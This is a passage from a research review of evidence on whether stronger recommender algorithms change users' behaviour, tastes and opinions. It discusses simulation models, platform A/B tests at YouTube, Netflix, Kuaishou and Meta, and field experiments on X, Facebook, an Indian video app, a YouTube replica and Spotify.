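Under other assumptions about how preferences change, a recommender needs almost no capability to influence users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for an item, written *a*, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Each time the user sees an item, their tastes turn towards it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it.

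Suppose a recommender shows the same item over and over. In one version of the model, where each showing has less effect than the last, the user's liking after t showings is given by:

1/aₜ² = 1 + (1/a₀² − 1)/(t + 1)²

A user who starts almost indifferent, with a liking of 0.1, reaches 0.74 after ten showings and 0.95 after thirty. The only information the recommender needs is that the user liked the item slightly at the start. It doesn't need to plan or have a detailed model of the user.

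For this model, Dean and Morgenstern design an algorithm that keeps a user's preferences roughly constant by balancing items that pull in different directions. It needs varied items and a good estimate of the user's initial tastes, which it must learn from reactions that also change those tastes. A better recommender could therefore shift preferences less than a worse one if its designers made stability the goal.

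The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge can have the opposite effect. Few people who hear one song thirty times in a row will like it more each time. If the model included boredom, the crude strategy would fail, and a recommender would need more skill to change someone's tastes. Whether stronger algorithms have more influence therefore depends on how people respond to repetition, which is an assumption in these simulations.

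### Language models as users

Some researchers now use language models as simulated users, so they do not have to write a rule for how tastes change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) traces the approach to RecAgent, a 2023 system, and says that some of these simulators have tried to reproduce filter bubbles, though in limited depth. In *AlignUSER* (2026), language-model agents with assigned personas browse pages of four items and choose what to view and how to rate it. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (2025) describes SUBER, a simulator in which language models play the users and a reinforcement-learning recommender trains on their responses. Researchers could use such a simulator to train a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one on the same simulated users and compare the effects.

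The comparison would be informative only if the artificial users changed as people do. *Mirroring Users* (2025) adjusts a language model so that its choices better match those of real users. The model receives a profile, a history and a list of items, and assigns each item a probability of being the one the user interacts with. These probabilities add up to one, so the simulated user always picks something and cannot close the app, which is one of the main ways real people limit a recommender's influence on them.

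Simulated users that match people's choices may also fail to match how their tastes change. A language model might accurately predict what a jazz lover will pick but not whether a year of jazz recommendations would make someone else a jazz lover. *AlignUSER* partly tests this by training on earlier behaviour and testing on later behaviour. But if most people's tastes hardly changed in between, a simulated user whose tastes never changed could still do well. A harder test would check whether simulated users given different recommenders diverge in the same way as real people in the records of a platform that randomly assigned them to those recommenders.

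## Live platforms: what improved algorithms have done to behaviour

Companies constantly test stronger recommenders against weaker ones on real users, so there is no need to assume how people react. But the published results almost always concern engagement, so they can establish that users' behaviour changed and offer at best clues about whether their preferences shifted. Interpreting a gain in engagement requires asking how the new system achieved it and whether it could have done so without changing users' preferences.

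### Longer horizons at YouTube and Facebook

In 2019 YouTube's engineers described a reinforcement-learning system that proposed videos for the home page and for the panel beside each video. The system's reward covered what users did over the following four to ten hours. It was one of many programs that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked their proposals.

The system had to learn from logs of what an older recommender had shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small simulation of the problem this causes. Ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old recommender mostly shows the worst ones. A new system that learns directly from the logged rewards chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time, and each of the two middle items 13.6% of the time, because the best item rarely appears in the log. The remedy is to weight each logged recommendation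 by the new system's probability of making it, divided by the old recommender's, which lets the new system find the best item.

On the live site, this correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos. Watch time did not change measurably, though people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for users seeing many recommendations at once, raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the gains can't be added together because each version served as the baseline for the next.

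These tests provide little evidence about long horizons, because both versions in each test had the same reward. The gains came from learning more accurately about videos the older system had neglected, which looks like better matching of videos to users. A reward that covers a few hours could train a system to keep someone watching all evening, but it is unlikely to train one to change their tastes over several months.

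*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a better test of the effect of a longer time horizon. YouTube's ranker had scored videos by their expected immediate engagement. The researchers made it score them by expected total engagement over several days, without changing the network's structure or inputs, and engagement rose significantly. Looking further ahead therefore does seem to increase use, but the system could have achieved this by avoiding clickbait, introducing people to new interests or building a habit, and total engagement doesn't distinguish between these.

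Facebook's change to its notifications is easier to interpret. Its older models predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification, and Facebook sent those with high scores. This favoured people who open the app every hour, who may click on almost any notification but would have come anyway. According to *Horizon* (2018), which describes Facebook's reinforcement-learning software, the new system estimates the long-term value of sending each notification and of not sending it, and sends it if the difference is large enough. It therefore favours people whose behaviour the notification will change.

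Facebook adjusted the cut-off to keep the volume of notifications close to its earlier level. The new system matched the old one at first, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Facebook called the improvement in activity significant but gave no figure. The gain reflects deliberate influence, at least over when people open the app. It doesn't show that their tastes changed, since a reminder can bring people back to something they already like.

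Companies' published gains from long-horizon systems can be tiny. *Future Impact Decomposition in Request-level Recommendations* (2024) tested one such system on a video platform with more than 100 million daily users. Compared with a ranker trained on responses to individual videos, it raised the number of daily users by 0.028% and the probability that a user would return the next week by 0.016%. The first increase amounts to about 28,000 more people a day, which a company may well value. But a system that had found a powerful way to make people want to come back would probably have a larger effect, at least given enough time.

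Gains may be small partly because it is hard to learn about long sequences of recommendations from logs. To evaluate a whole session, a system has to multiply the weights of all the recommendations in it. If the new system is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the session gets a weight of about 58. If it is half as likely, the weight is about 0.001. A few unusual sessions can then dominate what the system learns. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends this kind of weighting to whole sessions, so engineers were still working on the problem in 2026.

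### Larger models at Meta and Kuaishou

Most recent progress has come from models that, like X's, process a user's history as a sequence. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) observed that most industrial recommenders stopped improving as companies gave them more computing power. They built one for Meta that kept improving. They report that the largest version, with 1.5 trillion parameters, improved metrics in live tests by 12.4%. Their abstract doesn't name those metrics, so the figure may not refer to time spent.

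The model's quality also followed a power law over a thousandfold range of computing power, so each tenfold increase brought a similar proportional improvement. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a successor for choosing advertisements, in which a large model processes each user's history in advance and a lighter one runs while the user waits. Meta says that its performance also scales predictably. If the same holds for feeds, a company can make its recommender stronger by spending more on computing, without a new idea. But the power law describes how well a model predicts people, and nobody has published a similar curve for how much it changes them.

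A model can use ten thousand past actions to predict the next click without planning beyond that click. These models have mainly improved accuracy and the use of context, so any additional influence on users would more likely come from unplanned feedback than from a strategy to change their behaviour.

*CREAD* (2024) describes a more accurate way to predict how long someone will watch a video. In a five-day test on Kwai, an app run by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, the method raised watch time by 0.291%, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for a typical update. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Five days is probably too short for a gradual change in taste to have contributed much, but people could have watched more because they enjoyed the videos more or because they found them harder to stop watching.

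The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives results for Kuaishou's newer generative recommender, which the company trains further with reinforcement learning. In a test of different training settings, people watched for longer but saw far fewer videos. With the final version, which used a reward called the P-Score, both watch time and the number of videos seen rose.

| Reinforcement learning in OneRec | Watch time | Time in the app | Videos viewed |
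|---|---|---|---|
| Test of training settings | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |
| P-Score reward, main app | +0.21% | +0.26% | +0.17% |
| P-Score reward, Lite app | +0.71% | +0.22% | +0.35% |

In the first test, watch time per video rose by about 23%, while time in the app rose by less than 2%. Most of the change came from people skipping less and watching each video for longer within the time they already spent in the app. A company would have judged the test a great success by watch time but a failure by videos viewed. We can't tell from either measure whether users preferred the new feed.

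### Netflix with weaker recommenders

Most of these tests compare a system with its immediate predecessor. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to much weaker recommenders. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how behaviour on a large platform changes as recommenders become more capable, although the study only simulated the weaker recommenders.

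The researchers used 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, the appeal of a title depends on how well it fits the user's taste, which the model infers from everything the user has watched, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it:

appeal = fit with taste + recommendation bonus

chance of playing title j = exp(appeal of j) / (1 + sum of exp(appeal) over all titles)

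The 1 stands for the option of watching nothing. To separate the bonus from taste, the researchers used variation in what Netflix showed to similar users, some of it deliberately random. They also ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what viewers did.

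Engagement in the table is the chance that a user plays anything on a given day, with the current system set at 100. The last column compares how concentrated viewing is on a few titles.

| Recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing, against the current system |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 84 | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | 88 | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method ten years earlier | 96 | +37.5% |
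| Current system | 100 | – |

Each stronger recommender gets more engagement, but there is no common scale of strength, so we can't tell from the figures whether returns are diminishing. The size of the gain from matrix factorisation to the current recommender is also uncertain. The researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which could exaggerate the gain. But they also assumed that users would trust a worse recommender as much as they trust the current one, which could understate it.

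Zielnicki and colleagues also examine why users to whom Netflix recommends a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't see it recommended. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to selection, meaning that the users Netflix chose were already more interested. Exposure, the effect a recommendation would have on an average user, accounts for 6.8%. The other 41.9% is targeting, the additional effect a recommendation has on the users Netflix chose for it. Under matrix factorisation, the three parts would be roughly equal.

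An invented example shows where the targeting part comes from. Suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of playing a crime drama, a crime enthusiast has a 1% chance, and a recommendation triples the odds for both. The average user's chance rises by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%, and the enthusiast's rises by 1.9 points, to 2.9%. The enthusiast's chance rises more only because it was higher to begin with.

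This seems to be strong evidence for better matching, but the model partly assumes it. Each title's bonus is the same for every user, so in the model people respond differently only because their tastes and options differ. If Netflix had learned to find people who are easily swayed, the model could not represent them separately. It would also treat a taste that earlier recommendations helped create as the user's own. Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about users' welfare, because the implications for welfare depend on why engagement is higher.

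A later experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), followed about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement that Netflix made during the test. The improvements raised view hours by 0.37%, the number of different titles played by 1.2%, and the number of days on which subscribers played something by 0.21%. The last increase is about a twentieth of the estimated loss from setting the recommender back ten years.

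Aridor and colleagues also looked for signs that people were watching things that suited them less. The number of titles that people watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and positive ratings rose by 0.57%. But positive ratings and titles watched for 30 minutes both fell slightly as a share of what people played. The researchers suggest that the better recommender led people to try a few titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were naturally less successful. When they allowed for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the old ones.

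Viewing also shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones. Some of the simulated recommenders raised engagement by pushing everyone towards the same predictable tastes, which would probably have had the opposite effect. Better matching of titles to viewers is the most natural explanation, though each person's viewing could have become narrower while viewing across the service spread out.

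The experiment doesn't isolate capability perfectly, because some of the improvements changed the system's objective by altering how much weight it gave to plays, viewing time and ratings. The effects held steady or grew over the 60 days. Slowly shifting tastes could explain the growth, but so could the recommender, which was improving throughout. To tell these explanations apart, Netflix would have had to give both groups the same recommender afterwards and see whether they still chose differently.

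### A sleep campaign that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* did follow users after the experiment's two groups had returned to the same ranking rules. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the platform gave these clips a small boost in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m., and switched the boost off once a user had received one. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had no boost. About 18% of the users with the boost received a clip, compared with 2% of those without it.

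The campaign backfired. During that week, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The difference in overall use lasted about six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

The researchers think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The clips provided that data, and the system adjusted these users' feeds. The rival explanation is that the clips persuaded users, acting as advertisements for celebrities and making people want more of that kind of entertainment.

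To distinguish the two, the researchers split viewing into what the system supplied and how users responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played

Suppose a feed shows a user 100 celebrity videos and the user plays 30% of them. If the feed later shows 110 and the user still plays 30%, the system has changed. If it still shows 100 but the user plays 33%, either the user has changed or the system is choosing better celebrity videos.

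The supply of recommended videos did change. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained a larger share of recommendations, and the shift outlasted the boost. Users also played a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category, but the increase wasn't clearly greater in categories related to celebrities, as would be expected if the clips had worked as advertisements. People didn't watch more live streams, which the boosted feed didn't control, so they probably hadn't become fonder of the platform as a whole, though the researchers accept that they can't fully rule that out.

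The case for adaptation is fairly good, but some results fit that explanation less well. Games' share of recommendations rose by about 4%, while the share for celebrity videos themselves rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards. The researchers also report that the recommender adjusted most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. If the whole effect came from users who saw a clip because of the boost, those users' night-time use would have risen by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one clip of less than thirty seconds.

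Adaptation and persuasion can also happen together. If a clip had made someone keener on celebrities, the recommender would have learned from the resulting clicks and changed the feed in much the same way. Even if the researchers are right that the recommender only discovered tastes people already had, better matching kept users up later during a campaign meant to encourage them to go to bed. That is the kind of harm the third view emphasises, although the researchers didn't ask users whether they minded.

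### Whether changing one's tastes became harder

If recommenders do better when users are predictable, people might find it harder to move on from an old interest as the systems improve. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed measuring this with the barrier to exit, the effort a user must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed. They demonstrated the measure on film ratings from MovieLens, a non-commercial service. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, when Amazon's recommender became much more sophisticated.

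The measure gives each reader a score for each category, such as thrillers, by adding up their ratings of books in a given period, with more weight for books that fit the category well. The upper and lower thresholds are two standard deviations above and below the reader's recent average. A reader counts as having changed preferences when the score goes above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one. The barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between, so a reader whose scores on the way down are 5, 4 and 3 has a barrier of 12, while a reader with a single score of 4 has a barrier of 4.

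After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years. The trend is far too strong to be chance, but Rystrøm says it is no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

The data contain ratings but not what Amazon recommended, and most people who buy or browse never rate anything. Of about 15 million users, only some 50,000 had rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way. The early years have few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain. The study also has no comparison group. Amazon's range of books and its customers changed over the same twenty years, so the year is a poor proxy for the algorithm's strength. Even if users just gave higher ratings in general, the barrier would rise, because the measure adds ratings up.

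A more basic problem is that the barrier can be measured only for people who got past it. If the recommender had kept a reader on thrillers for twenty years, that reader would never fall below the lower threshold, so would not appear in the results. If Amazon's system had become extremely good at keeping people to their old tastes, this measure could have missed it.

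## Field experiments on opinions and tastes

A platform's records show what people click and watch, but not what they think. To find out whether recommendations change opinions, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then surveyed them. Most of these experiments compare a company's algorithm with no algorithm, for instance a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because the two feeds differ in content and purpose as well as capability, a difference in opinions between the groups would show that the choice of feed mattered, but not that a more capable algorithm would have a larger effect.

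### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest effect on opinions so far. In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on one of the two, picked at random. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off with people who kept it.

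Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political views 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift in views would carry someone in the middle of the range past about 5% of other people. The index covers policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Partisanship, wellbeing and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other) did not change detectably. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

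Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the index of views moved by 0.02, if anything in the conservative direction. The 95% interval, calculated from the published significance test, is about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a return to more liberal views as large as the shift in the other experiment.

The averages for the four groups make the asymmetry easy to see.

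| Feed before → during the study | Score for Republican policy priorities (0 to 1) | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Did not view President Zelensky positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 0.378 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 0.425 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 0.433 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 0.443 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

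After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, former chronological users were roughly level with people who had used the algorithm all along, and people who gave it up stayed at that level. The algorithm would produce this pattern if its influence built up within weeks and then lasted. But the experiment randomized only who switched within each starting group. Participants had chosen their starting feed themselves, so the similarity between the second row and the last two could be a coincidence.

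### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and that of liberal posts by about 3%, though liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

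People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so posts from these new accounts would keep appearing in it. The researchers checked the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher there than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it introduced, and may go on reading much the same political posts.

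This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Few people ran the extension at the end of the study, and the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to follow particular accounts, so the follows may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it. If the explanation is right, the lasting effect is partly a list of followed accounts that the algorithm helped to shape, and views that depend on that list would not count as a preference shift in the strict sense. The researchers also surveyed people who were still on their assigned feeds, so we don't know whether the new opinions would have lasted after the exposure ended.

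The two starting groups may also react differently. Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. People who switched the algorithm on had previously avoided it and may have been unusually sensitive to it. The estimate for this group comes from about 1,200 people. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

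Four outside researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the study's design but warned against generalising from it. Ramón Salaverría pointed out that seven weeks is too short to measure the effects of years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán noted that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the same experiment might give a different result today.

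In the comment most relevant to manipulation, Walter Quattrociocchi says the shift in opinion may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. The algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in the United States in 2023 included a lot of conservative politics. In another country, the same system might push opinion the other way. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so his politics are not needed to explain the slant.

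The experiment provides good evidence that X's algorithm influenced users' opinions, but hardly any about whether that influence served the algorithm's objective. Engagement rose, but posts in the algorithmic feed had collected nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people could have used X more simply because the posts were more gripping. Showing user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense would require evidence that the system would have ranked posts differently if opinions could not change.

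### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier and better-known experiment found no significant effect on opinions. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and left others on the usual ranking. The first group spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

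This result agrees with the switching-off half of the X experiment and has the same limitation. Before the study, participants had gathered their friends, pages and groups while the algorithm was running. Suppose it had moved their views by 0.12 standard deviations in their first months on the site, through pages they still follow. Turning it off later would leave the pages and the views in place, so the measured effect would be zero. The finding is a rough guide to what would happen if Meta stopped ranking posts for three months, but it doesn't show how much the ranking had influenced people before the study began.

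The comparison was also imperfect because people with chronological feeds were still exposed to recommender systems. According to Iyer, they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, replacing some of one company's recommendations with those of others. Their friends also still had ranked feeds, which affected what those friends found and shared.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some intended to make untrustworthy news less visible, so the algorithm changed during the experiment for the group that kept it. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

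Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If such content made up 10% of a chronological feed, it would make up 5.9% of an algorithmic one. Reversing a 24% fall would raise the algorithmic feed's share to about 7.8%, and the difference between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%. The emergency measures could therefore account for around half of the algorithm's apparent advantage, although this estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly.

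The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects the result on opinions, because the researchers compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's ranking that was unusually cautious for part of the study. The ordinary version's effects on opinion may or may not have differed more from those of the chronological feed. Outsiders can't tell, because Meta has not disclosed exactly when it made most of the changes or what each one did.

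### Random posts in India

Followed accounts are less likely to explain the null result in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025). The paper studied an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, which it calls TipTop. For a month, the platform showed two million randomly chosen users posts drawn at random, while six million others kept their personalised feeds. TipTop users typically don't follow one another, so old follows could do little to preserve the previous feed.

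The random feed cut time on the platform by 35% and the number of "toxic" posts people saw by 27%. Kalra uses "toxic" for political posts that a Google classifier rates as abusive, to identify attacks on India's Muslim minority. People who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% fewer such posts than similar users with personalised feeds. Those who had previously seen the least saw more of them, about 13 in the month instead of 10, because random selection gave them posts that the algorithm had been keeping from them.

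People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but partly compensated for the change by becoming 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, Kalra found no detectable difference between the two groups' political attitudes. Kalra concludes that existing tastes mostly drive behaviour, and uses a model to estimate that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

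This is probably the best field evidence for the sceptics. The change to the feed was drastic, the sample was enormous and users didn't have to volunteer. But the evidence about attitudes is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. Kalra says the survey could rule out differences of about five percentage points. On X, switching the algorithm on changed the main attitude measures by between 4.7 and 7.4 points, so the TipTop survey might only just have detected an effect of that size. Kalra's experiment also switched personalisation off, and attitudes formed over years may not fade in a month. The model assumes that preferences are fixed, so it can't settle this.

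### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

To separate the effect of YouTube's algorithm from viewers' own choices, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots that began by copying the viewing histories of real people. As Liu and colleagues summarise the result, an extremist history quickly stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations once a bot switched to moderate videos. A user's list of followed accounts on X does not adjust itself in this way. But the bots switched because researchers programmed them to, and a person whose views had become more extreme might not want to.

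Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

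The slanted system changed what people watched. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share among conservatives by 12 points. It had little effect on people's opinions. The two exceptions were in one experiment, where some conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right, and some moderates 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They consider this evidence against the popular claim that YouTube radicalises large numbers of people, but say it does not cover long exposure or small groups of vulnerable viewers.

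The slanted system changed people's choices by 6 to 12 percentage points, which is only a quarter to half of a video for someone making four choices. The researchers also randomly gave moderates a liberal or conservative opening video, and this had a larger effect on them than the recommendations did. Some of the resulting differences in attitude were two or three times the smallest algorithm effect the experiments could reliably detect. So the videos could evidently persuade people, but the slanted recommendations replaced too few of them to matter much in one sitting.

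A regular viewer makes thousands of such choices, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or fade between sessions. Neither system was designed to maximise anything, and a less capable recommender could be just as slanted as a more capable one.

### Reordering hostile posts

Researchers can get a larger effect by choosing the content deliberately. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's "For You" feeds on X as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. The extension counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. For a week in summer 2024, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted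 extra ones into other participants' feeds. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed, and 1,256 people finished the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with three years or more of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. People who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. The feed with more hostile posts resembles the anger feed, except that the researchers chose posts for their hostility, whereas X's ranker chooses them based on predicted reactions.

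Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in affective polarisation over seven weeks, while Piccardi and colleagues produced one in a single week. The difference is probably due to how precisely each study targeted the relevant posts. Switching from one X feed to the other slightly changes the whole mix of posts, but Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen. It did not need to predict how any particular user would respond. A crude rule can therefore affect people's feelings if it targets the right content, which is consistent with the view that the choice of objective matters more than the strength of the optimiser.

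It is unclear whether a company's optimiser would select this change. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and think any effect is likely to be small, but their figures make this less certain than they suggest.

| Change to the feed | Posts liked, usual → altered feed | Posts reshared, usual → altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| More hostile posts | 4.48% → 5.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |
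| Fewer hostile posts | 4.96% → 4.15% | 0.74% → 0.46% |

All four differences suggest that hostile posts are more engaging. The rates of liking rose by 22% and fell by 16% in relative terms, far more than the changes of under 1% that companies usually look for in A/B tests. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have failed to detect a true effect that X would consider huge. The experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but not whether a system that maximises engagement would learn to do this.

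### Displayed ratings and people's own ratings

Tastes in entertainment may be easier to move than political opinions, which have many sources besides a feed. In a laboratory, researchers can also control exactly what the recommender shows people. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three such experiments. In two of them, participants saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system, watched a television programme, and then rated it themselves. The displayed rating pulled their own ratings towards it. The effect was linear, so a displayed rating twice as far from the normal one moved people's ratings about twice as far.

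This effect can mislead a system that learns from ratings, as an invented example shows. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars, and each displayed rating pulls her a fifth of the way towards it. The system wrongly predicts 4.5 stars and shows her that number, so she gives the programme 3.3. The system's measured error is 1.2 stars, although its real error was 1.5. It now looks more accurate than it is and has learned to overestimate how much she likes such programmes, even though nobody designed it to influence her.

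The size of the pull depended on how reliable people believed the system was, which suggests that they were not just reacting to a number on a screen. A more capable recommender might therefore influence people more without planning to. If people trust it because it is usually right, they may defer to it more when it is wrong. It would make fewer errors, but each one could have a larger effect.

Participants rated the programme immediately after watching it, so the experiments do not show whether they enjoyed it more or only described it differently. Testing for a lasting change in taste would require recording what they chose to watch some weeks later, with no ratings shown.

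### Personal podcasts against popular ones

The experiment that comes closest to comparing a strong recommender with a weak one took place on Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens showed a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network picked the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. The shelf looked the same and was in the same place for everyone, and both methods were meant only to get people to listen to podcasts.

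The personalised shelf increased the number of podcasts people streamed by 29%, from a low base of about 0.08 per person. The gain came from more people trying podcasts. Those who would have listened with either shelf streamed slightly fewer with the personalised one.

Holtz and colleagues also used Shannon entropy to measure how varied each person's listening was. It is the sum of −s ln(s) over all categories, where s is a category's share of the person's listening. Someone who divides their time equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69, someone who spends 90% of it on one of the two scores 0.33, and someone who listens to only one category scores 0. Among people who played any podcasts, the average score was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. Part of this difference could come from the shelf attracting people who would otherwise not have started listening, but the researchers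 estimate that variety also fell among those who would have listened anyway. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another. A recommender that matched existing tastes better would produce both effects, because each person would hear more of the categories they already liked, and those categories differ from person to person.

People with personalised recommendations also streamed 10% more podcasts in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter, such as search and their own library, and their choices there were about 3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. But the recommendations may only have supplied information, as in Freitas-Groff's example of the YouTube channel. The shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast, so new listeners had to find later episodes elsewhere.

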